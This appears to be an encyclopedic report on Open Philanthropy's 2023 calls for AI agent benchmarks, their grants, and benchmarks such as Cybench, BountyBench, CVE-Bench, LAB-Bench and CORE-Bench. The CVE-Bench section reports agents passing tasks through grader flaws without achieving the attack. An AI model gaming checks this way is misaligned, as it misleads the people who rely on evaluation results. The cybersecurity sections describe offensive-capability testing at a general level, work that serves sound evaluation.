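# Grants and Projects Funded Under Open Philanthropy's AI Capability Evaluation Calls

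## The two 2023 calls and the grants made under them

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has supported work on the safety, security and governance of artificial intelligence since 2015, and by early 2025 it counted more than 310 grants in that field, totalling over $450 million. In November 2023 it opened two requests for proposals. The benchmarks call was for tests of how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks, and the impacts call was for studies and forecasts of the effects of language models on the world.

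A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, such as GPT-4, trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Open Philanthropy defined an LLM agent as an LLM combined with a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, using a browser or terminal if needed, and returns the results to the model. Researchers call this program a scaffold. A chatbot can tell a criminal how to steal someone's identity, but a capable agent could carry out all the steps itself. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems.

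In *Two New Requests for Proposals*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) announced both calls on November 10 and gave disagreement among experts as the reason. Some experts expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. Others thought anecdotes and narrow tests had made LLMs seem more capable than they were, and expected them to have a modest effect on a few sectors.

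Open Philanthropy thought existing benchmarks could not settle the matter. Most of them, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU, measured how accurately a chatbot answers self-contained questions. A few put agents into text adventures or video games, whose relation to real work is unclear. Most of the rest had agents look up simple things on websites, and even a perfect score would be weak evidence about harder work. Open Philanthropy also drew on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, in which subject experts and forecasters debated catastrophic risks. Sceptical and worried participants made the same forecasts for benchmarks like MMLU. A result that both groups already expect cannot change either group's mind, so the foundation wanted tests on which they would expect different results.

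### Terms of the benchmarks call

Applicants had to produce a suite of tasks in which an agent pursues an objective by acting on an external environment, such as a virtual machine or the internet, and report the results of running at least one baseline agent on it. Open Philanthropy expected to pay $0.3 million to $3 million per project over six months to two years, including computing and access to commercial models. Anyone could apply, and companies could receive money restricted to the project.

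The foundation wanted to be able to extrapolate from the scores to three extreme capabilities: replacing or outperforming people in professions that make up a large share of the labour market, causing large-scale destruction (such as stealing billions of dollars or spreading bioweapons), and greatly accelerating research, especially AI research. It judged proposals mainly by what it called the "three Cs": construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

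Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how closely a test score reflects the ability its makers mean to measure. For example, when an interviewer asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, some give a cheerful answer because it sounds better, so the score overstates their well-being. Open Philanthropy had the ambitious aim of measuring how much impact LLM agents will have on the real world in the near future. It therefore preferred tasks from real professions, with as little simulation as cost and safety allow. Games faced a higher bar because nobody knows what a given level of skill at chess implies for the economy, and sceptics and believers would interpret the same score in opposite ways.

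Open Philanthropy wanted the hardest tasks in a suite to be consequential enough that a wide range of researchers would expect an agent that could solve them to have a massive economic effect or pose massive risks. Its working threshold was lower and required only a task that takes a human expert in a fairly common and lucrative profession a few hours or more. One of its examples came from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who had proposed telling an AI system to make a million dollars. Most tasks in a suite could be shorter and simpler.

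The foundation wanted a continuous scale because scores on several LLM benchmarks had jumped quickly from below 10% to above 50%, giving little advance warning. It was unsure how to prevent this but offered some ideas. Graders could give partial credit, for instance by having experts rate from 0 to 100 how close an agent came, or by counting how often a human had to help. Designers could include tasks of increasing difficulty, from changing one feature in a small program to restructuring a large one. They could also choose tasks with an open-ended measure of success, such as improving the performance of a small AI model, where a more competent agent can always do slightly better.

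Open Philanthropy was willing to give up other properties that benchmark makers usually value to get these. A single task could take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run. Human judges could do the scoring, and two runs of the same agent could end differently. Ten or twenty tasks would be enough, whereas WebArena, a well-known benchmark of tasks on websites, has 812. But with pass-or-fail scoring, each success in a suite of twenty tasks moves the result by five percentage points, so a small suite yields a continuous scale only if the partial credit works well.

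The foundation would not fund projects to improve agents and test them on existing benchmarks, although a project could incidentally improve agent design while setting a baseline. It also ruled out question-and-answer tests of a bare model, tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests, measurements of values or fairness, and beneficial applications such as tools for doctors. It excluded refusal tests because it wanted to know how competently agents act when they do not refuse.

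Open Philanthropy also considered whether hard benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI, and concluded that the risk was real but that the benefits outweighed it. A critic later objected that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who build AI agents.

### Opening, closing and succession

The impacts call was broader than the benchmarks call and much smaller. Its *Request for Proposals* suggested randomised trials of whether LLM products make workers more productive, polls of the public, interviews with people who deploy agents, collections of real cases and expert forecasts. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it would probably reject more proposals than under the benchmarks call, because it expected them to vary more in how well they served its priorities. On April 5, 2024, it cut the application to a form of at most 300 words and announced a "hiatus" from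 May 3 so that it could focus on other priorities. The hiatus became permanent. Open Philanthropy made $2 million in grants under the call, about half of it for a panel of experts who forecast AI progress.

The benchmarks call closed on July 26, 2024, after Open Philanthropy had made $25 million in grants under it. The foundation's progress report for 2024 is among the sources that mention a "2024" call on the impacts of LLMs. This is most likely the impacts call of November 2023, since no separate 2024 call is known.

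In February 2025 Open Philanthropy announced a successor call in *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million and a deadline of April 1. Good Ventures attributes to this call a June 2025 gift of $3,390,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, where Dawn Song leads work on a benchmark that covers cyberattacks from start to finish.

### The grants

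Open Philanthropy recommends grants and Good Ventures usually pays them, so both publish lists of grants. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* had 2,161 entries across all causes, each with a recipient, an amount, a date and a short description. Twenty-three awards, totaling $21,456,247, came from the benchmarks call. A dash marks an unknown detail.

| Recipient | Lead researcher | Amount | Award date | Subject | Listed by |
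|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | — | $2,946,250 | March 2024 | Biology research | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University | Percy Liang | $2,937,000 | July 2024 | Cybersecurity | Good Ventures |
| New York University | Alex Leader, Dan Zhao, He He | $2,077,350 | July 2024 | Cyber operations | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland | Yizheng Chen | $1,721,079 | — | Cybersecurity | Good Ventures |
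| Center for Open Science | — | $1,700,000 | July 2024 | Evaluating, replicating and conducting research | Good Ventures |
| Algorithmic Research Group | Matthew Kenney | $1,052,500 | August 2024 | Acceleration of AI research | Good Ventures |
| Princeton University | Karthik Narasimhan | $1,045,620 | May 2024 | Software engineering | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University | Tatsunori Hashimoto | $880,000 | — | Ideas for machine learning research | Open Philanthropy |
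| Princeton University | Arvind Narayanan | $863,143 | — | AI research and development | Open Philanthropy |
| Friedrich Schiller University Jena | Kevin Jablonka | $828,979 (€786,060) | — | Structure of organic molecules | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Illinois Foundation | Daniel Kang | $800,000 | January 2024 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |
| Boston University | Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster | $756,396 | July 2024 | Academic machine learning research | Good Ventures |
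| University of California, Berkeley | Koushik Sen | $739,866 | — | Software engineering | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Oxford | Jakob Foerster | $622,167 | September 2024 | Replicating computational science and engineering papers | Good Ventures |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Graham Neubig | $547,452 | March 2024 | Web-based work of engineers, managers and accountants | Good Ventures |
| Cambridge in America | Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke | $517,693 | July 2024 | Data science | Good Ventures |
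| Straumli | Paul Bricman | $400,000 | — | Cyberoffense | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthew Kenney | Matthew Kenney | $397,350 | September 2023 | Acceleration of AI research | Open Philanthropy |
| Daniel Kang | Daniel Kang | $265,000 | April 2025 | Hacking | Good Ventures |
| ETH Zürich | Florian Tramèr | $130,000 | September 2024 | Adversarial attacks on published defences | Good Ventures |
| Forecasting Research Institute | with Jacob Steinhardt's lab | $100,000 | — | Forecasting | Good Ventures |
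| University of Minnesota | Dongyeop Kang | $74,132 | June 2024 | Legal tasks | Open Philanthropy |
| Harmony Intelligence | — | $54,270 | June 2024 | Autonomous moneymaking | Good Ventures |

Fourteen of the sixteen awards with a known date are dated 2024. No award exceeds the planned maximum of $3 million, and five are below the planned minimum.

Scientific and AI research received about $10.0 million of the total, and cybersecurity, including the Zürich project on adversarial attacks, received about $8.3 million. The remaining projects, on subjects ranging from software engineering and office work to law and forecasting, received $3.1 million, or 14%. Funding heavily favoured the first two areas, although the programme's stated aims began with the replacement of people in large professions. The project on legal work received $74,132, and the one closest to Suleyman's million-dollar test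 received $54,270. The lists contain no explanation for this imbalance. Good proposals on ordinary jobs may have been scarce, or the foundation may have cared more about cyberattacks and automated research because they bear more directly on catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy thanked three of the lead researchers (Liang, Hashimoto and Tramèr) for comments on a draft of the call.

### What the lists leave out

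The foundation's stated total of $25 million dates from July 2024, so it cannot include Kang's April 2025 award. Without that award, the known grants total $21.2 million, about $3.8 million less than the stated figure. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Grants funded by other donors could explain the gap. Funders other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and its database generally omits their grants. That share covers all causes, so it may not hold for a single call, but two or three such grants would be enough to close the gap. Open Philanthropy described the database as "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of its work and said it might retire the database.

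Listed amounts also change. Good Ventures updated the Harmony Intelligence figure in June 2025 and does not show the earlier one. A sum of today's entries can therefore differ from what the foundation had committed when it announced its total.

The credit lines are not reliable either. Good Ventures describes the Boston University project without naming the call, though the project's subject, size and date all fit it. One version of the Open Philanthropy entry for Hashimoto's project credits no call, while the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark* credits one. In at least one case, grantee and funder seem to disagree. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge announced in *Alexandru Marcoci awarded funding from Open Philanthropy* (April 2024) that the benchmarks call would pay for hackathons on whether LLMs can check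 the findings of social science papers. Marcoci's partners included Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa. What looks like the same project is in the database as a $174,112 grant to Ottawa, under Brodeur, but Open Philanthropy credits it there to the impacts call.

The foundation credited grants to the benchmarks call even when they fell outside its application period. Good Ventures dates the earlier support for Kenney's work to September 2023, two months before the public could apply, and Kang's second award came nine months after the call had closed. A credit to the call therefore shows that a grant was part of the programme, but not that the recipient won it in an open competition.

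### The dispute over paying for measurement

The benchmarks call was large enough to change the make-up of the foundation's spending on AI safety. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, written by an outside observer in October 2024, put the foundation's grants for technical AI safety that year at $28 million, of which 68% had gone to evaluations and benchmarks, mostly under this call. The author had downloaded the grants database, removed policy grants and sorted the rest by research area, usually by the grant's name alone, and warned that there were errors.

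Excluding evaluations, technical safety funding had fallen from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83% in two years. The author distinguished "direct" work, which tries to make systems safe today, from "investment", which brings benefits later through trained people or reduced uncertainty, and counted evaluation as investment. The author worried that benchmarks would provide an excellent understanding of when frightening AI systems emerge, but would not stop anyone from building them or lead anyone to act once they exist.

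Open Philanthropy's own figures are consistent with the 68%. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) puts the foundation's 2024 spending on benchmarks for LLM agents at roughly $25 million. If other technical work received the projected $10.8 million, benchmarks would account for about 70% of the combined total.

Coefficient Giving explained its reasons for the spending most fully in the successor call. Many proposals for governing AI rely on "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to do something burdensome, such as pausing training or improving security, if its system passes a certain threshold of capability. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can agree on such a rule, since the developer need not act unless its system passes the threshold. But the rule works only if someone can reliably tell when that has happened, and Coefficient Giving feared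 that existing evaluations were not mature enough for that. The British and American AI safety institutes had already used two benchmarks funded under the earlier call, Cybench and LAB-Bench, to test new models before their public release.

A more hostile critic commented on the announcement of the successor call in February 2025, calling the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies "safety-washing" and arguing that no decision could follow from results on tests like Cybench or RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. The announcement's author, writing for Open Philanthropy, replied that the companies were not the main audience for evaluation results and that voluntary frameworks should not govern model releases in the long term. The author called Cybench and RE-Bench "useful, if imperfect, proxies" for skill at cyberattacks and machine learning engineering, and said that their results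 already informed company policies and governance proposals, but that the tests would have to become harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them.

This reply answers the charge of uselessness better than it answers the worry of October 2024. If the companies' own promises are not what matters, the value of a benchmark depends on whether governments act on it, and the foundation's evidence on that was discouraging. Berger reported less political appetite for AI safety in 2024 than in 2023 and cited the California governor's veto of a bill that would have required developers to assess risks before deployment.

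## Cybersecurity benchmarks from four universities

Five of the grants, worth about $7.8 million in total, went to teams at Stanford, the University of Illinois, the University of Maryland and New York University for tests of how well LLM agents carry out cyberattacks. Hacking suits the benchmarks call well because people do it professionally, it can cause a lot of damage, and a program can usually check whether an attack worked. It is harder to find tasks that resemble real attacks and stay difficult for more than a year or two.

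### Stanford: Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) presents 40 tasks and acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy. The paper came out in August 2024, only a month after Open Philanthropy's grant to Percy Liang's team, so much of the work probably preceded the grant.

The tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams practise breaking into deliberately insecure systems. The organisers hide a string of text, called the flag, in a website, a program or an encrypted file. A team submits the flag to prove that it exploited the weakness. The same check works for an AI agent, since a program can compare the agent's answer with the correct string.

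Earlier benchmarks of this kind used competitions for high-school or university students. The Stanford team chose four competitions for professionals, held between 2022 and 2024: HackTheBox (17 tasks), SekaiCTF (12), Glacier (9) and HKCert (2). The tasks cover skills including cryptography, web security, forensics and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The team preferred recent tasks because their answers were less likely to be in the models' training data, and wrote a solution for each task to prove that it was solvable.

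Zhang and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it. This is more objective than the ratings that competition organisers often assign in advance by their own judgement. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes and are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. However, an ordinary professional would presumably need much longer than the fastest team, since HackTheBox alone drew 4,493 teams, according to Zhang and colleagues' announcement of the benchmark. Times from different competitions are also hard to compare.

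In each test, the model receives a task description, some files and access to a computer with standard security tools. It has 15 rounds to find the flag and can run one command per round.

Most tasks were too hard for the models of 2024, so scoring only complete solutions would have shown little about the models' abilities. The team therefore divided each task into subtasks, which are questions about the steps towards the flag. One task involves a website whose code accidentally contains a username and password, and whose second login check has a flaw. The agent has to answer five questions in order: one on which file contains the login details, one on which file contains the flaw, two on the nature of the flaw, and one on what the flag is. OpenAI's GPT-4o got only the second question wrong, so its subtask score was 4/5, or 0.8. Its "subtask-guided" score, which counts only the last question,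 was 1. A third score, the "unguided" score, comes from a separate run without the questions, in which the agent gets 1 for finding the flag and 0 otherwise.

The team averaged each score over the 40 tasks. These were the results with one attempt per task:

| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
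| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22b Instruct | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B Chat | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Partial credit for subtasks distinguished the models much better than captured flags did, as Open Philanthropy had hoped, but it also ranked them differently. The model o1-preview answered the most subtasks but captured only four flags. Recognising the parts of an attack seems to be a different skill from carrying one out, so the subtask score should not be read as progress towards a complete attack.

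The choice of scaffold affected scores too. Zhang and colleagues gave the two strongest models three attempts with each of four scaffolds. A scaffold with a more flexible terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unguided score from 17.5% to 20.0% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10.0%, perhaps because the extra options also complicated the work.

### Official use and saturation of Cybench

The American and British AI safety institutes used Cybench to test models before release, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to Coefficient Giving. Anthropic also used it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025), a later paper from the team that built Cybench, describes it as the only open-source cybersecurity benchmark in the institutes' tests. A plausible reason for choosing Cybench is that the British institute and OpenAI kept their own capture-the-flag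 tests private, so outsiders could not repeat them.

Scores on Cybench then rose quickly. OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025 led Princeton HAL, a leaderboard for AI agents, with 25%. In April 2026, Anthropic published the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved every task it was given in all ten attempts. Among earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 89%, Sonnet 4.6 96%, and Opus 4.6 also 100%. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, for technical reasons, and corrected errors that had marked some right answers as wrong. About 20 months after the benchmark's release, it concluded that Cybench was saturated and no longer informative about the best models.

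Some of the increase may come from memorization, since the competitions published their challenges with detailed solutions that newer models could have seen in training. But Anthropic's other results leave little doubt that ability grew as well. They also show differences and weaknesses that a perfect Cybench score doesn't capture. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both have perfect scores on Cybench, but on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks about known flaws in real open-source software, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview 0.83. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment and found no new way out of a well-configured sandbox, a sealed-off test computer.

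In its successor call, Coefficient Giving described Cybench as measuring "a precursor" of the capabilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe. It noted that the benchmark does not directly test whether an agent can discover elite zero-day vulnerabilities. Zero-day vulnerabilities are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.

By the summer of 2026, this ability mattered most. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra. When it released GPT-6 Astra, it confirmed that the model had reached that level. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can therefore find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit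 them without a human directing each step. Cybench could not have measured this change, because earlier models already had perfect scores.

### Stanford: BountyBench

The Stanford team acknowledged that capture-the-flag challenges are not real-world tasks. For BountyBench, which Open Philanthropy also funded, it used 40 security flaws in 25 open-source systems that people rely on. The flaws had earned awards of $10 to $30,485 through bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders who report security flaws. Each award is a rough price for the work, since an organisation had checked the report and paid for it.

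Each flaw yields three tasks, for a total of 120. In a Detect task, the agent receives the software without any hint and has to demonstrate a flaw. In an Exploit task, it receives the details of one flaw and has to show that an attacker could use it. In a Patch task, it has to repair the flaw.

Detect tasks are the hardest to score because the agent could find almost anything. The grader runs the agent's attack on the original software and again on repaired versions. If the attack works on the original but fails once a particular flaw is fixed, it must depend on that flaw, and the agent gets credit. The agent also gets credit for causing obvious damage, such as making the server unavailable. Unlike a captured flag, this method identifies which flaw the agent found. But an agent that exploits a flaw missing from the team's list without causing obvious damage gets no credit.

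The design also lets testers delay saturation by giving fewer hints as agents improve. Agents get no hint in Detect and the full report in Exploit. Between these, testers can reveal only the general type of weakness, or the type and the report's title.

In the May 2025 launch tests, each agent had up to three attempts per task. Claude Code and Codex CLI are Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding products, while the other agents used a scaffold based on Cybench's.

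| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch | Value of Detect tasks solved | Value of Patch tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | $3,720 | $14,152 |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% | $2,400 | $14,422 |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% | $1,350 | $13,862 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% | $1,025 | $11,285 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% | $1,080 | $3,832 |
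| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% | $125 | $4,318 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% | $0 | $4,420 |
| o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% | $0 | $3,216 |

The coding products were much better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the products' code-editing tools help with repairs but do little for attacks. Refusals may also have contributed, since the two Codex agents declined on safety grounds in 14.1% and 11.2% of cases. But Claude Code never refused and still had a gap of 30 percentage points, so refusals cannot fully explain the difference.

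Zhang and colleagues report that agents completed $69,508 worth of Patch tasks and $9,700 worth of Detect tasks, but these figures are sums over all eight agents, so the same flaw can count eight times. The best single agent detected flaws worth $3,720. No agent's total came near the largest award of $30,485, so an agent can apparently repair 90% of the flaws and still miss most of the award money. The awards measure what organisations pay for help with defence, which may be far less than the damage an attacker could do.

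The Detect results are stronger evidence than they look, because the agents could not have memorised most of what they found. Flaws worth $7,920 of the $9,700 became public only after the model's training data ended.

### Illinois: CVE-Bench

Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois was already known for its work on AI hacking, which Open Philanthropy had partly funded. Adams (2024) reports in *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* that the group's best agent, based on GPT-4, could exploit 73.3% of the vulnerabilities in a set of test websites. Kang had discussed the results with congressional staff. The second of his two grants for hacking benchmarks covers two years, according to Good Ventures.

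In a talk titled *CVE-Bench*, Kang described capture-the-flag challenges as essentially training exercises. The group's benchmark, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), instead takes its tasks from the US government's database of publicly known flaws, in which each flaw has a "CVE" (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. It uses 40 flaws in free, open-source web applications, including online shops, website builders and AI tools. All date from a six-week period in 2024 and have a severity of at least 9 out of 10. Each flaw took 5 to 24 hours of work to set up and reproduce. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences funded part of the research, and the American AI safety institute helped develop the benchmark.

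The agent receives the address of a working copy of the application and a list of eight goals, such as reading secret files, changing the database, logging in as an administrator or making the site unavailable. Achieving any one goal counts as success, and there is no partial credit. The agent receives no information about the flaw in the "zero-day" setting, while in the "one-day" setting it receives the short public description, as an attacker would soon after the flaw became known.

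Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4o with three scaffolds. In their results section, they report a best success rate of 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting, but in the introduction they give 13% for the one-day setting. All of these rates are far below the 73.3% success rate on the group's earlier websites, even though GPT-4o was a newer model. The scaffold designed for Cybench had a success rate of only 2.5% in the one-day setting with five attempts. It works best with a clear target, while attacks on real applications require more exploration.

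One scaffold, AutoGPT, did better without the description than with it. It sometimes found an easier flaw than the one the team had selected. A success therefore shows that the agent broke into the application, but not that it could exploit the critical flaw the task is based on.

In the BountyBench paper, the Stanford team criticised CVE-Bench because outsiders could not easily confirm that its tasks were solvable. CVE-Bench turned out to have a more serious problem, which was that agents could pass tasks without solving them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines for finding such errors. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%.

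*CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes the two main corrections to the benchmark. Three tasks required the agent to make the application contact a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether the server had been contacted, and agents passed by contacting it themselves. Fixing this lowered success rates by up to 10%. In nine other tasks, the grader gave credit if a certain instruction appeared in the database's log, even if it had never run. Agents now have to retrieve actual data, which lowered success rates by up to 32.5%. This is presumably a relative decline, since nine tasks are only 22.5% of the benchmark.

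The benchmark may also still undercount successful attacks. Bulanek (2026), in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, found that it records a failed attack whenever the grading program crashes. Crashes are most likely after an attack that disrupts the application, so the strongest agents would lose the most credit. Bulanek, who runs a company that sells automated security tests, offers no corrected scores but reproduced the crashes without any AI model and submitted repairs to the Illinois team.

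Because of these revisions, scores from different versions are hard to compare. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on version 2.1, and Kimi-K2.5 did best. With a simple scaffold and 16 attempts, it solved 20.0% of the tasks in the zero-day setting and 37.5% in the one-day setting. With a scaffold that revises its own instructions and tools after each failure, it solved 37.5% and 45.0% in a similar number of attempts. CVE-Bench could therefore still distinguish between these models in May 2026. OpenAI was still using it in April 2026, in the system card for GPT-5.5.

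### Maryland and New York University

The other two grants account for almost half of the $7.8 million. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Maryland two years of funding for Yizheng Chen's team to develop a benchmark of LLMs' cybersecurity capabilities. It also funded a New York University project on agents' capabilities in "cyber operations", which Alex Leader, Dan Zhao and He He lead in partnership with New Foundry. Open Philanthropy names no resulting paper or benchmark in its descriptions of the two grants.

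The New York project is separate from the NYU CTF benchmark, a set of 200 challenges from a competition that students at the university organise. Zhang and colleagues discussed that benchmark in the Cybench paper as concurrent work by another team. None of the grant's three leaders is among the benchmark's authors, and Open Philanthropy does not mention the benchmark in its description of the grant.

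## Benchmarks of scientific and AI research

Seven of the grants, worth about $8.6 million in total, paid for tests of whether AI can do research. Research is harder to grade than hacking, because a program can confirm within seconds that an agent has captured a flag, while it may take months to find out whether an idea is good. Most of the funded teams therefore tested parts of research that have known answers, such as finding facts in papers or rerunning published code. A team at Stanford tested research ideas directly, and needed more than a hundred researchers to write and judge them.

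### Biology: LAB-Bench and its successors

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that aims to build semi-autonomous AIs for scientific research, received the largest single grant under the benchmarks call. In July 2024 it published LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions about the practical work of biologists. Several of its makers, by then at the company Edison Scientific, released a harder version in 2026. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, explain how the tasks changed:

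| Skill | LAB-Bench (2024) | LABBench2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | Find a particular paper and choose the right answer | Answer in free text; also search patents and clinical trials |
| Figures and tables | Read an image supplied with the question | Read the image, find it in the full paper, or find the paper too |
| Databases | Look up specific entries | Look up more obscure entries in more databases |
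| Laboratory protocols | Find the error in a protocol | Find the error in a longer protocol, sometimes a PDF |
| DNA and protein sequences | Work on sequences printed in the question | Also read them from files or retrieve them |
| Molecular cloning (copying DNA into a new carrier) | Answer a question about one part of a procedure | Design the whole procedure |

LAB-Bench was an odd fit for a call that asked for agent tasks and excluded question-and-answer tests. Its literature and database questions come closest to agent tasks, since a model needs search tools to answer them reliably. The figure questions require no action. Laurent and colleagues describe the multiple-choice format as a concession that made grading easier.

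When LAB-Bench launched, models did badly on its questions about protocols, sequences and cloning. Database questions were among the hardest, because few models could search. The British and American AI safety institutes soon used LAB-Bench alongside Cybench in their pre-release tests. By February 2025, Coefficient Giving was citing it as an example of a saturated or nearly saturated test, because an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of five categories.

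Two categories out of five are weak evidence of saturation. Models later passed the human score on cloning, although Laurent and colleagues warn that the human comparison in that category has weaknesses. Database questions, however, were still difficult for the best models at the start of 2026.

LABBench2, which has about 1,900 tasks, also suggests that the original LAB-Bench format overstated the models' abilities. Laurent and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro on both versions, and accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2, depending on the model and the type of task. Much of the difficulty was in finding the information. On questions about figures, models did well when given the figure, less well when they had to find it in a paper, and worst when they had to find the paper first. Biologists usually have to find the figure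 themselves, which LAB-Bench did not test.

Results on the sequence tasks were similar. With tools such as code execution, the models did much better and had similar scores, but all of them did very poorly when they had to retrieve the sequence from a database themselves. For tasks with many valid answers, such as designing the short pieces of DNA that start a copying reaction, a program simulates the reaction to check whether the design works. LABBench2 includes no hands-on laboratory work and no projects that last for days.

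The FutureHouse team had meanwhile moved towards agent tasks with *BixBench* (2025), which has more than 50 scenarios and nearly 300 questions on biological data analysis. An agent has to explore a dataset and run its own analysis before it can answer. *BixBench3*, published in August 2026, extends this to whole studies. The agent receives a research objective, raw data, and guidance on methods taken from a published paper, then carries out the full analysis. Graders assess the 138 files and results it produces across 20 studies. This is much closer to what Open Philanthropy requested in 2023, though the guidance means the agent does not have to decide how to approach the problem.

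### Reproducing published results: CORE-Bench

Arvind Narayanan's team at Princeton chose computational reproducibility as its task, which means obtaining a study's results again from its own code and data. Scientists already do this and often fail, because authors forget to record which software versions they used and old code breaks on new machines. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined a 2022 challenge in which independent researchers tried to reproduce machine learning papers. Of 28 papers that came with code and data, only 18 were completely reproducible.

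The benchmark uses 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine. All come from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code with everything needed to run it. Each paper yields one task at each of three levels, for a total of 270. The scores below are from the launch tests in September 2024, on the half of the papers the team had set aside for testing. The team built CORE-Agent by adapting AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, to the benchmark in a few days, mainly by adding hints and a check on answer format.

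| Level | What the agent receives | What it has to do | GPT-4o with AutoGPT | GPT-4o with CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | Find the answers in the output | 35.6% | 60.0% |
| Medium | The code, instructions and a file that sets up the software | Run the code and find the answers | 37.8% | 57.8% |
| Hard | The code, data and a short introductory file | Install the software, work out how to run the code and find the answers | 6.7% | 21.5% |

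A typical question asks for a neural network's accuracy after a certain amount of training, or for a value shown in a chart. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and calculated a range in which the result of another run would probably fall. An answer within that range counts as correct. The agent passes a task only if it answers every question about the paper correctly, and every task includes at least one question that it can't answer by guessing. The three levels show at which stage of the work agents fail. In 2024 that stage was installing software, and agents often tried to install the same library repeatedly. When the team raised the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task, GPT-4o's score on the Hard level rose only from 26% to 31% on the papers used for development.

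Scores on the Hard level then rose steeply, but better models were only part of the reason:

| Model | Scaffold | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | CORE-Agent | Original | 21.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent | Original | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | Original | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | Original | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | Grading corrected by hand | 95.5% |
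| Claude Opus 4.6 | CORE-Agent | Version 1.1 | 100% |

Opus 4.5's score rises by 53 points across its three rows, without any change of model. In late 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code instead of the Princeton scaffold, which added about 36 points. Carlini also noticed grading errors, which the Princeton team confirmed. The team accepted the model's answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth, which was impossible to solve because a dataset was no longer online. These corrections added the other 18 points. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, posted in December 2025, the team explained that such errors had been hard to see while the best agents scored about 20%. Stronger agents found valid methods that the graders had not expected.

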